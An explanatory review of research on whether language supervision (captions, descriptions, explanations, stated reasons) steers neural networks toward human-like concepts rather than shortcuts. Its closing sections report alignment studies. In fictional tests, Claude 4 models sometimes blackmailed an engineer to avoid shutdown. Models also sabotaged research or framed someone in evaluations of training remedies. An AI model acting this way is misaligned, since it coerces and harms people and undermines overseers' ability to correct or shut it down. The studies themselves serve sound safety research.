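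$$-\log \sum_{t \in T^*} p(t \mid \text{context}),$$

where $T^*$ contains the original word and its synonyms. The model can now satisfy the training algorithm with any word that expresses the concept.

They trained nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters this way, on only about two million tokens each. The models' judgments of sentence similarity moved closer to people's, and increasing the weight of the new penalty brought them closer still. Replacing the synonyms with random sets of words did not have this effect, so the gain came from grouping words by meaning. The models also improved on questions about science and general facts, but the new penalty made no difference on questions about everyday physical situations.

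## Does pairing images with words make visual concepts more human?

Adding vision to a text model that is already trained does little for its word concepts, but words may be more useful to a network that is learning to see. A photograph of a wolf shows fur, snow, trees and sky, and nothing in the pixels marks the wolf as the subject. A person who captions the photograph "wolf at dusk" identifies the wolf as the subject. A network that learns from millions of such captions might therefore pick up human categories.

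### How caption matching works

The best-known network of this kind is CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people write all sorts of things next to a picture. A network that predicted only which words occurred, ignoring their order, learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times faster. Switching to the easier task of matching whole captions to images made learning another four times faster.

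CLIP has two encoders. One converts image $i$ into a vector $x_i$ and the other converts caption $j$ into a vector $t_j$, both scaled to length 1. Their similarity is $s_{ij} = x_i \cdot t_j$. For a batch of $N$ images with their captions, the training algorithm minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

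The first fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right caption for image $i$, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. After training, CLIP can classify a photograph without further examples. The text encoder converts the name of each category into a vector, and CLIP picks the name whose vector is closest to the photograph's. On ImageNet this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an image network trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs.

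Suppose a batch contains just two pairs, a horse eating grass and a parked car, each with its caption. Each image has a similarity of 0.9 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other one. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of the right caption is

$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+e^{2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-7}} \approx 0.999.$$

The penalty is about 0.001, and the pressure to raise the correct similarity further is about 500 times weaker than if the network were guessing, so training has almost stopped for this pair. To get this far, the network had to detect a horse and some grass, but it didn't have to detect which one was eating the other.

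Real batches are harder because they contain many more wrong captions. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs at a time, and if all the wrong captions had a similarity of 0.2, the right one would get a probability of only about 3 percent at this temperature. But the temperature is adjusted during training, and they let it fall as low as 0.01. At that setting, a lead of 0.2 over every wrong caption is enough for a probability above 0.9999. The content of the wrong captions matters more than their number. People hardly ever write captions like "the grass is eating the horse", but if that had been the wrong caption in the batch of two, with a similarity of 0.89, the right caption would have had a probability of about 0.52 and the network would have had a good deal left to learn.

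### Word order and relations

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks trained on captions learn word order. Each network had to choose between an image's correct caption and a version with two parts swapped, so guessing would be right half the time. CLIP was right 62 percent of the time on attributes, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door", 56 percent on spatial relations and 61 percent on verbs. BLIP, another network of that time, reached 88 percent on attributes but gave a probability of 81 percent to a caption in which the grass eats the horse.

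They also shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections and had the networks match the shuffled captions with images. Most networks did almost as well as with the original captions. Contrastive training is the same matching task, so a network can do well at it without learning word order.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical version of this argument in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*. They prove that a text encoder can reach the optimum of an idealised contrastive objective and still fail to separate a caption from versions with words swapped, replaced or added. An encoder that does separate them reaches the same optimum, so the objective gives it no advantage. The theorem shows that encoders with this failure exist, but it does not show that training produces them.

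CLIP's encoders do seem to capture which attribute belongs to which object. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read this from a single CLIP vector, and the probes were right 96 percent of the time. On comparison vectors built to behave like bags of words, accuracy fell to 66 percent for images and 85 percent for text. Each encoder retains the information that the cat is crouched and the door is open, so a test of either one alone would suggest that CLIP has the concept. But the similarity CLIP computes between image and caption hardly reflects that information.

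Newer networks of this type still have the problem. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, point out that earlier tests paired images that differed in 97 percent of their pixels on average, so a network could find the right match from the general look of the scene. They built 1,776 pairs in which the images differ by a single edit, such as a red tin turned blue, and only 8 percent of pixels change. A network passes an item if both correct combinations of image and caption have higher similarities than both wrong ones. Random numbers would pass 16.7 percent of the time. All 22 networks scored below that. The best, Google's SigLIP-2, scored 13.9 percent, and the smallest original CLIP scored 4.4 percent.

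A network fails an item whenever it gives one caption a slightly higher similarity than the other regardless of the image. This bias would explain the lowest scores more simply than Delisle and Perona's conclusion that networks systematically favour the wrong combination. CLIP has biases of this sort. On an earlier test of spatial words, it picked "on" correctly 92 percent of the time and "under" 22 percent.

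When one object changed colour, the networks passed 17 to 52 percent of the items, but when two objects swapped colours, 21 of the 22 networks passed less than 6 percent. They register that the picture contains something red and something blue, but the match doesn't depend on which object is which colour. The exception, DreamLIP, passed 18.6 percent of colour swaps. Its developers had replaced the web captions with detailed descriptions and matched several short pieces of each description to the image. This suggests that the lack of detail in ordinary captions is part of the problem.

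Yuksekgonul and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, adding very similar images and captions with scrambled word order to each batch. This greatly improved scores on their own test. On CompoSET, the resulting network, NegCLIP, scored 7.0 percent and an ordinary CLIP scored 7.8, so Delisle and Perona conclude that the training does not transfer. But that CLIP divides images more finely and was trained on a different dataset. The original CLIP of the same size as NegCLIP scored 4.4 percent, so the scrambled captions may have helped a little.

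Models that process the image and the text together, as chatbots do, can do much better. On 200 of the items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.5 percent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 13 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 12 percent. Both companies have since released stronger models. The three tested models chose between two options instead of producing similarities, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the encoders' scores. *Auto-Comp* (2026) reports that both kinds of model do worse as the number of objects rises to three, and that nearly all do better on "above" and "under" than on left and right.

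### Signs of more human concepts

There is good evidence that networks trained on captions are closer to people on single objects, though the usual measure, representational similarity analysis, shows only a small difference. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 networks with human judgments of the 1,854 THINGS objects. On this measure, the correlation was about 0.5 for CLIP networks, which are trained on captions, and about 0.4 for networks trained on labels and for most self-supervised networks, which are trained on images alone.

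They then made the test harder by removing the objects' names. An algorithm received the human table of distances $D$ and the network's table $D'$, and had to work out which row of one corresponded to which row of the other. It looked for the matching weights $\Gamma$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl},$$

where $\Gamma_{ik}$ is large if human object $i$ goes with network object $k$. If a network places the dog among the other objects just as people do, the algorithm can match dog to dog from the distances alone. Random matching would get about one object in 1,854 right. Several CLIP networks reached about 20 percent, and the best reached 26.2 percent. The better label-trained networks reached about 10 percent, and the self-supervised ones stayed at chance.

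Not all the CLIP networks did this well. In the solutions with the smallest total, many networks trained with labels or captions were at chance too. When Takahashi and colleagues took each network's best result from 500 attempts, most of those networks reached about 10 percent, while no self-supervised network exceeded 1.5 percent. So the difference between training with and without words is better supported than the difference between captions and labels. Takahashi and colleagues also note that the networks differed in design and training images, and that the odd-one-out task encourages people to think about what things are, which favours networks trained on words.

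Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language modulates vision*, removed one of these differences by comparing three networks with the same architecture. MoCo learned from images alone, by giving similar vectors to an image and an altered copy of it. ResNet-50 learned from one-word labels, and CLIP from captions. They compared the networks with people's similarity judgments of 95 everyday objects, of 14 fruits and vegetables, and of the THINGS objects. CLIP matched the judgments best, followed by ResNet-50 and then MoCo. The order was the same when they counted only the part of the judgments that each network explained and the other two did not.

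They found a similar advantage for CLIP in predicting activity in the part of the visual cortex that recognises objects, mostly in the left hemisphere, where language processing is usually concentrated. Among 33 stroke patients, those with weaker connections between this region and a language area tended to have activity there that CLIP predicted less well and MoCo predicted better. This is hard to explain if CLIP's advantage comes only from training on more pictures, though it is a correlation in a small group. But the three networks had trained on different images. In an earlier comparison that the researchers cite, a CLIP-style network and a self-supervised one trained on the same images, and CLIP's advantage in predicting brain activity shrank.

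Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, compared individual concepts in CLIP and DINOv2, a self-supervised network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a list of 24,576. One direction in CLIP responded to photographs of car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The nearest counterpart in DINOv2 missed some of these pictures, and other directions responded to details such as crumpled metal. Another CLIP direction responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. DINOv2's best candidate for "Brazil" also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but most strongly to lamps.

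Pictures of a crash and of a cartoon crash have little in common besides what people call them, so captions are a plausible source of the shared direction. But the evidence is a handful of examples that the researchers found by hand. The "accident" direction also responded to damaged metal in general, so its name is somewhat too specific. CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on different images, so a larger share of Brazilian scenes in one model's training data could explain part of the second example.

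### The same images with and without captions

The official version of CLIP was trained on 400 million images, while that of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, was trained on 1.28 million. To remove this difference, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and for 20 passes through the data. Only CLIP received the captions. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's vectors and measured its accuracy.

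| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| New photographs of ImageNet categories | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |

The captions made no difference on ordinary categories, and they did not make the network more robust to new photographs. Radford and colleagues had found CLIP much more robust than label-trained networks of equal accuracy. The controlled result suggests that this robustness comes largely from CLIP's training images.

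Captions helped a great deal with cars and noticeably with birds. Liu and colleagues conclude that language helps with fine distinctions, but the results for flowers don't fit. Captions can teach only the distinctions that people write down, and perhaps captions on the web give a car's model more reliably than a flower's species.

The two networks also grouped images differently. Liu and colleagues looked for pairs that one network placed close together (similarity above 0.8) and the other far apart (below 0.5). The pairs that only CLIP placed together tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same writing, while those that only DINO placed together tended to share colours or visual style. This supports the "accident" example, this time with both networks trained on the same images. CLIP's sensitivity to writing is useful for some tasks. When the researchers connected each network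 to a language model, CLIP answered 47.5 percent of questions about text in images correctly and DINO 40.0 percent, with little difference on most other questions. But grouping images by their writing is unlike human judgement, since people don't normally consider a mug and a poster the same kind of thing because both have "coffee" printed on them.

Other ways of using language did not improve on this. Replacing CLIP's loss with a newer one, or its text encoder with a large pretrained language model, slightly lowered average accuracy. CLIP's advantage is therefore narrower than comparisons of the official networks imply, although 10 million images is a small training set by current standards. Liu and colleagues did not compare their networks with human similarity judgments, so it is still unknown how much of CLIP's lead in matching those judgments would remain under the same control.

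### Guiding a classifier with language

Researchers can also use language to train an ordinary classifier without a caption for every image. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, using a small language model with fixed weights.

In the explicit method, the language model converts a description of each class into a vector. For each batch of $N$ images, the training algorithm computes a table $S_v$ of similarities between the images' vectors and a table $S_l$ of similarities between the descriptions of their classes. It then minimises

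$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N^2}\left\lVert S_v - S_l\right\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. This resembles representational similarity analysis, except that training changes one table to fit the other. If "lizard" and "leaf" have dissimilar descriptions, the penalty pushes their pictures apart even when both are green.

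The implicit method uses no descriptions. It passes the image's vector through the language model's layers on the way to the classifier, and training adjusts everything except those layers. Gowda and colleagues suggest that the language model filters for meaningful features. But each image enters as a single token, so the attention layers, which normally relate the words of a sentence to one another, have no other tokens to relate it to.

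They tested both methods for general accuracy and for reliance on shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the intended concept in training but not elsewhere. The test of general accuracy used TinyImageNet, which has 200 kinds of object. In Skewed-CelebA, the network classifies faces as male or female after training mostly on blonde women and non-blonde men, so hair colour is a shortcut. In Waterbirds, it separates waterbirds from landbirds after training on pictures in which the background usually indicates the type of bird.

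| Test | Labels only | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 58.7% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| Blonde women | 92.2% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| Non-blonde women | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

The explicit method did best on TinyImageNet and also when the researchers tested the same network on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, where it raised accuracy from 10.6 to 15.0 percent. On the faces, both methods reduced the network's dependence on hair colour. The difference in accuracy between blonde and non-blonde women fell from 64 points to 48 with explicit guidance and 43 with implicit guidance.

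The guided networks recognised waterbirds better in general, but they depended on the background as much as before. Accuracy on land backgrounds rose by about half, but accuracy on water backgrounds rose too, and the difference between them went from 64 points to 65 and 67.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement on faces came from language. There are only two classes, so apart from the 1s for pairs of images in the same class, the table $S_l$ contains a single number, the similarity between the two descriptions. Gowda and colleagues ran controls for this. When they assigned the descriptions to the wrong classes, overall accuracy on the faces still rose from 61.3 to 68.9 percent, compared with 72.1 percent for the right descriptions. In the implicit method, shuffling the language model's weights, which destroys what it had learned, still gave 70.9 percent, compared with 75.9 percent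 for the intact model. About two thirds of each gain therefore did not depend on what the words meant.

With more classes, the content of the descriptions mattered more. In one test, the network learned the same objects in six styles, one style at a time, from photographs to quick sketches. Correct descriptions raised accuracy from 24.2 to 27.7 percent, class names alone raised it to 26.3, and wrong descriptions raised it only to 24.8. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, wrong descriptions lowered accuracy.

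This fits what descriptions of whole classes can convey. They show which kinds of thing are alike, so they can correct a network that groups a lizard with a leaf or separates a photograph of a crash from a cartoon of one, but they do not show which part of the picture the word refers to. If nearly every waterbird in the training set has water behind it, a network that detects water gives the right labels. It also represents pictures of waterbirds as similar to one another and different from pictures of landbirds, so it satisfies both terms of the loss almost as well as a network that detects the bird. A caption that says only "a gull" has the same limitation, unless the batch contains another caption that fits the water and not the bird.

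## Can descriptions and explanations teach the intended abstraction instead of a shortcut?

A person teaching a child the word "waterbird" can rule out the water in the background by saying, "It's a waterbird because of its webbed feet, and it would still be one in a forest." That sentence contains information that the labelled pictures lack, however many there are. Researchers have tried to get networks to use this kind of information, first in small artificial worlds and more recently when training chatbots.

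### Why examples leave the choice open

Suppose someone teaches the made-up word "dax" by showing red triangles, which are all daxes, and blue circles, which are not. The learner then meets a red circle and a blue triangle, which never appeared in training. Each could be a dax or not, so four rules fit the examples. A dax could be anything red, any triangle, only a red triangle, or anything that is red or a triangle.

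More red triangles and blue circles don't help. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a rule $h$ after seeing examples $D$ is

$$p(h \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(D \mid h')\,p(h')}.$$

All four rules predict the labels with certainty, so $p(D \mid h) = 1$ for each, and their relative probabilities do not change. The learner's conclusion therefore depends on which rules it favoured beforehand, a preference researchers call its inductive bias.

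Take a learner that considers only "anything red" and "any triangle", and starts with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The teacher points to a red triangle and says, "This is a dax because it has three corners." Suppose that teachers who mean triangles mention the shape nine times out of ten, and teachers who mean red things mention it once in ten. The probability of the triangle rule rises to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.79,$$

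and a second remark of this kind, made independently, raises it to 0.97. A thousand more red triangles without comment would have left it at 0.3.

The right example, such as a blue triangle labelled "dax", could also rule out the colour rule. But someone would have to notice that colour and shape coincide in the training set before looking for such an example, whereas a teacher who explains the label only has to know what the label depends on. The learner must still understand the explanation, and Quine's "gavagai" argument applies to its words too, but separating colour from shape requires much less than fixing a word's reference completely.

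### Teaching an agent to explain its choices

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind found a way for explanations to help a network trained from scratch, even though such a network starts out understanding no words. They used reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Their agent moved around a small two-dimensional room with four objects in it, and saw the room as an image.

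In one experiment, three of four objects had the same colour, shape and texture, and the fourth differed in all three. The agent received a reward for walking onto the odd object, which it could identify equally well by any of these features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it relied on.

Some of the agents also learned to produce sentences. When an agent stood next to an object, it had to predict a description of the object. After choosing, it had to predict an explanation such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". Each agent's sentences mentioned only one of the three features. The training algorithm minimised

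$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ penalises wrong words and $\lambda$ was 0.033. The agents never received the sentences as input, and the rewards were the same for all of them.

Agents without explanations chose the object with the unique colour 55 percent of the time, the one with the unique shape 24 percent and the one with the unique texture 15 percent. Agents that had learned to explain one of these features chose by that feature 96 percent of the time for colour, 88 percent for shape and 86 percent for texture.

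A much simpler network shows how predicting words could change the choice when the rewards stay the same. Suppose it represents an object by two numbers, $a c$ for colour and $b s$ for shape. Here $c$ is 1 if the object's colour is unique and −1 otherwise, $s$ is defined the same way for shape, and $a$ and $b$ are how strongly the network encodes each feature. The network scores the object by $w_1 a c + w_2 b s$, with both weights starting at zero. In training $c$ always equals $s$, so gradient descent changes $w_1$ in proportion to $a$ and $w_2$ in proportion to $b$. Colour's contribution to the score is then proportional to $a^2$, and shape's to $b^2$.

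If the network encodes colour twice as strongly as shape, colour counts four times as much, and the network will choose by colour when the two conflict. Learning to predict words for shapes forces it to encode shape more strongly. Once $b$ is twice $a$, shape counts four times as much as colour. The network then relies more on shape, but it still encodes colour and can still use it.

The real agents were far more complicated, but their learning is consistent with this picture. In a related task, only one feature was relevant in each room, and the objects matched in pairs on all the others. The agents learned to predict the sentences well before they learned to choose the right object. Agents with explanations solved the task 91 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for agents without. The agents without explanations had learned to find the odd object by position and sometimes by colour,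 but hardly ever by shape or texture. In a three-dimensional version with a first-person view, agents with explanations succeeded 93 percent of the time and agents without succeeded 30 percent of the time, while guessing would give 25 percent.

### What the explanations had to contain

To test whether any extra prediction task would improve a network's representations, whatever its content, Lampinen and colleagues gave some agents sentences drawn at random from all the possible ones. These did not help. Sentences that were true of something in the room but unrelated to what the agent was doing helped, but learning was much slower. The researchers also had the agents in the two-dimensional room reconstruct the whole image, which carries far more information than a sentence, but this did not make up for missing explanations.

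How the agents received the sentences mattered too. Giving them explanations as input did not help, and it hurt their performance when they also had to predict the explanations, presumably because they could copy the sentence without working out anything about the objects. Another group of agents spent half their time on a simpler exercise, where they received a word such as "red" and a reward for picking the red object. They learned the properties of the objects but did not get better at the main task. The researchers ran that comparison only twice per condition, so the evidence from it is weaker than the evidence for the main results.

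Explanations made the most difference when the agent had to find out which feature counted. In each episode only one feature determined the reward, and the agent had three trials to discover which one before a final trial worth ten times as much. In the first three trials, it could use a "magic wand" to change the colour, shape or texture of one object and see whether picking the newly unique object brought a reward. Agents trained with explanations that named the relevant feature later chose correctly 97 percent of the time in easy episodes and 91 percent in hard ones, without receiving any explanations, while agents trained without them stayed at chance.

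In all these experiments, a program with access to the right answer generated the explanations by filling in a template. Each property had its own word, which meant nothing to the agent beforehand, so arbitrary codes would presumably have worked as well as English. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that predictions in some other form could probably serve the same purpose. The results show that making a network name a feature can steer its generalisation towards that feature, but not whether the way people actually describe things adds anything.

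### Human descriptions and literal ones

*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) addressed this question by comparing descriptions that people wrote of four-by-four boards of red and white tiles with literal descriptions of the same boards.

The researchers needed boards that reflected human expectations. They showed a participant a random board with one tile covered and asked which colour the tile should be if the board followed "a very simple rule". The next participant saw the board with that answer filled in and a different tile covered. After 15 passes through all 16 tiles, the random boards had turned into patterns that people find natural, such as lines and simple shapes. This procedure is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard method of sampling from a distribution by redrawing one variable at a time, with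 people doing the redrawing. The researchers ran 100 of these chains with 272 participants and kept the 500 most frequent boards.

For comparison, they trained a small neural network to predict a covered tile on the human boards from the other 15, which it did correctly more than 99 percent of the time. They then used the network in place of the participants to generate control boards from random starting points. These had about as many red tiles as the human boards, 7.4 on average compared with 8.4. But the network can't have matched the human answers on every possible board, or it would have generated the same boards as the participants. It had to fill in tiles on boards unlike any it had trained on, and there its answers reflected its own biases.

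The task was to uncover the red tiles on a hidden board. The agent started with one red tile showing and received a point for each further red tile, with a bonus for the last, and lost a point for each white one. The researchers compared the number of white tiles $n$ that it uncovered with a simple strategy of picking random tiles next to known red ones:

$$z = \frac{n - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over 1,000 runs of that strategy on the same board. A lower score is better. An agent that knows what kinds of pattern to expect can guess where the next red tile is.

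People did better on the human boards than on the control boards. The baseline agent did better on the control boards, although it had trained only on human boards. It had learned to do the task, but evidently by using different regularities from the ones people use.

The researchers then added a second term to the loss, much as Lampinen and colleagues had done:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + c\,\lVert \hat\psi - \psi \rVert^2.$$

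Here $\psi$ is a vector that represents the hidden board, and $\hat\psi$ is the agent's prediction of it. The source of $\psi$ varied by condition. In one condition, people had described each board in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, and a language model converted their descriptions into vectors. In another, a template listed the row and column of every red tile, and the same language model converted the list. A third condition used the board itself, with no description.

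| What the agent predicted | Better on |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | Control boards |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
| List of red tiles | Control boards |
| Human descriptions | Human boards |
| Programs without subroutines | No significant difference |
| Programs with learned subroutines | Human boards |

Human descriptions reversed the baseline's pattern. They improved performance on the human boards more than any other condition did, but lowered it below the baseline on the control boards. The agent had therefore acquired expectations like people's, including their disadvantages. Literal lists didn't have this effect, and a lack of information can't explain why, since a literal list contains all the information about a board.

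People described the boards in terms of lines, letters and shapes, which for most boards was shorter than listing coordinates. "A line across the top" and "a line across the bottom" both use the concept of a line, even though the two boards may have no red tile in common. An agent that has to predict such descriptions benefits from representing the boards as similar, while one that has to predict lists of coordinates only needs to track individual tiles.

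The last two rows of the table show results from a test of whether this depends on language. Kumar and colleagues used DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs, to write a program that draws each board. The programs moved a pen around the grid with basic commands such as "move", "turn left" and "pen down". In one version, DreamCoder could also save repeated sequences as new commands, one of which drew the U shape that people mentioned in their descriptions. The agents predicted vectors from the neural network that guides DreamCoder's search. They did significantly better on human boards than on control boards when the vectors came from the version with saved commands, but the difference was not significant without saved commands ($p = 0.11$).

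An agent can learn human-like expectations without language if its training target contains reusable abstractions. Training on English sentences can fail to produce those expectations if the sentences contain no such abstractions. Boards that people described briefly tended to have short programs, but only when DreamCoder could save commands for reuse. People and DreamCoder seem to have found some of the same abstractions because compressing the same boards was useful to both.

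A significant difference for one kind of program but not the other doesn't show that the two kinds differ from each other. Also, the language model that converted the descriptions into vectors was trained on ordinary sentences, so it may have produced poor vectors for lists of coordinates. The result with programs makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because it involved no language model.

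Language still has a practical advantage. Kumar and colleagues note that a template with the right abstractions might have worked as well as human descriptions, but somebody would have had to know which abstractions to include. They got their abstractions by asking people to describe the boards, without deciding in advance that lines or letters mattered. DreamCoder found its own abstractions, but it searched for patterns in boards that people had already shaped and used drawing commands that the researchers had chosen.

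### When a language model supplies the definition

Collecting human descriptions becomes expensive in larger worlds, and later researchers turned to language models for this knowledge. Andi Peng and colleagues did this for robots in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024). A user describes a task in words, and a language model decides which features of the scene matter for it. The system hides the other features, then trains the robot on a few demonstrations. If the task is to fetch a piece of fruit, the robot never sees the irrelevant features that happened to accompany the fruit in the demonstrations, so it can't rely on them. In simulation, this made the robot more robust to such coincidences. This protection is stronger than in the earlier experiments, where the agent could still see every feature, but it depends on the language model choosing the right features to hide.

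Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, had a language model write the definitions of the concepts themselves. Their agents played three Atari video games using logical rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". Human experts had previously defined "left of" by hand for each game. In GRAIL, a small neural network $v$ takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and outputs a number from 0 to 1 for how true it is that one is left of the other. GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet writes a short program $g$ that does the same. Training minimises

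$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \left(1 - \gamma\frac{t}{T}\right) c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ measures how much $v$ and $g$ disagree over a 49-by-49 grid of positions, $c$ is the weight of this penalty, $t$ is the current training step and $T$ is the total number of steps. If $\gamma$ is 1, the penalty shrinks to nothing by the end.

The definition is needed because rewards alone don't determine what a concept in a rule should mean. They don't require the network named "left of" to track left rather than right, or even to track a spatial relation that a person would recognise. This is the dax problem with rewards in place of labels.

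In a simplified version of the game Kangaroo, without enemies, the results were as follows.

| Source of the spatial concepts | Average score in Kangaroo |
|---|---|
| Expert's definitions | 3,683 |
| Claude's definitions, unchanged | 910 |
| GPT-4o's definitions, unchanged | 1,112 |
| Learned from rewards alone | 1,280 |
| Learned from rewards and Claude's definitions | 3,625 |
| Learned from rewards and GPT-4o's definitions | 3,540 |

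The language model's definitions and the rewards together nearly matched the expert, but neither was enough alone. This advantage did not hold in the underwater game Seaquest, where concepts learned from rewards alone scored 953, about the same as GRAIL with Claude's definitions (981) and better than GRAIL with GPT-4o's (874).

It is hard to say whose concept such an agent has learned. The two language models initially defined "left of a ladder" differently. GPT-4o's definition covered almost the full width of a floor but was too narrow vertically, while Claude's covered nearly the whole height of the screen and cut off sharply at a certain horizontal distance. In Kangaroo, the agent's performance improved as its concepts moved away from their initial definitions. "Left of a ladder" came to mean to the left of the ladder and on the same platform. In Skiing, where the player moves downhill,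 "left of a flag" came to mean to the left of the flag and still above it, since that is when the player has to steer.

A person who played these games would probably use the words in much the same way, since people also adapt "left of" to the situation. But other changes don't look like human usage. Some agents applied "left of the ladder" to positions near a ladder on a different platform. Others counted the player as "on the ladder" mainly near the top platform, even when the ladder in question was lower down, probably because reaching the top brought a large reward. These errors usually appeared when the weight of the definitions was too low.

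Both kinds of change increased the disagreement with the language model's definition, so the size of the disagreement can't be used to tell them apart. Shindo and colleagues found the errors by looking at maps of where each concept applied. They did not ask people to judge the same positions, which would have tested agreement on cases directly. The language model's definitions came indirectly from human usage, and the rewards then changed them into whatever made the rules work. When the researchers fixed the concepts and trained agents on the full game of Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's definitions had the highest score, at 8,155. But it reached the goal only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 with the expert's definitions.

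### Reasons in the training of chatbots

Current language models already know what a triangle is, but they can still fail to learn the broad principles of conduct their developers intend, because a finite set of good examples also fits many narrower rules. In fictional tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, and the good behaviour they learned there did not reliably carry over to the tests, where they could act by themselves, for instance by sending emails.

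In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model acted harmfully in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the response | about 3% |
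| The same, with almost three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

The surprising second row comes from about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a situation very like those in the tests and did nothing wrong. But an assistant that leaves blackmail material alone might do so because blackmail is wrong, because it is busy with another task or because it never considered the possibility. In many of these examples, it carried on with its work. For the third row, the researchers generated responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and to act openly and within the rules, then removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets, but it was more likely to say why in the third row's examples.

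The advice data differed much more from the tests. In it, a user asks for help with an ethical problem, such as a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by evading oversight, and the assistant gives a considered answer. The assistant faces no temptation and uses no tools. Yet three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. The advice data also improved the model's behaviour more in a separate, broader audit. Training on the test-like dilemmas lowered the rate of harmful actions in the tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

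This is good evidence that the content of the responses matters more than the action they end in, but weaker evidence that the reasons made the difference. The added instruction could have changed the tone, detail and quality of the responses along with the reasoning. The last row leaves out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, and this revision may change the advice as well as the explanation. A control that attached equally long and thoughtful reasons to the wrong cases, like the random sentences of Lampinen and colleagues, would help separate these possibilities. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why several of their methods work.

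Varying the examples also helped, as it would with the dax. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to some of the ordinary safety conversations. Although the tools were of no use for the user's request, performance in the three tests improved faster during training, presumably because good behaviour no longer coincided so closely with the absence of tools.

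### Teaching principles through documents

A developer can also describe the principles directly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out how the company wants Claude to behave and why. Kutasov and colleagues had language models write many documents about it, along with fictional stories about AIs that follow it, and trained a model on these before the usual examples of conversation. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

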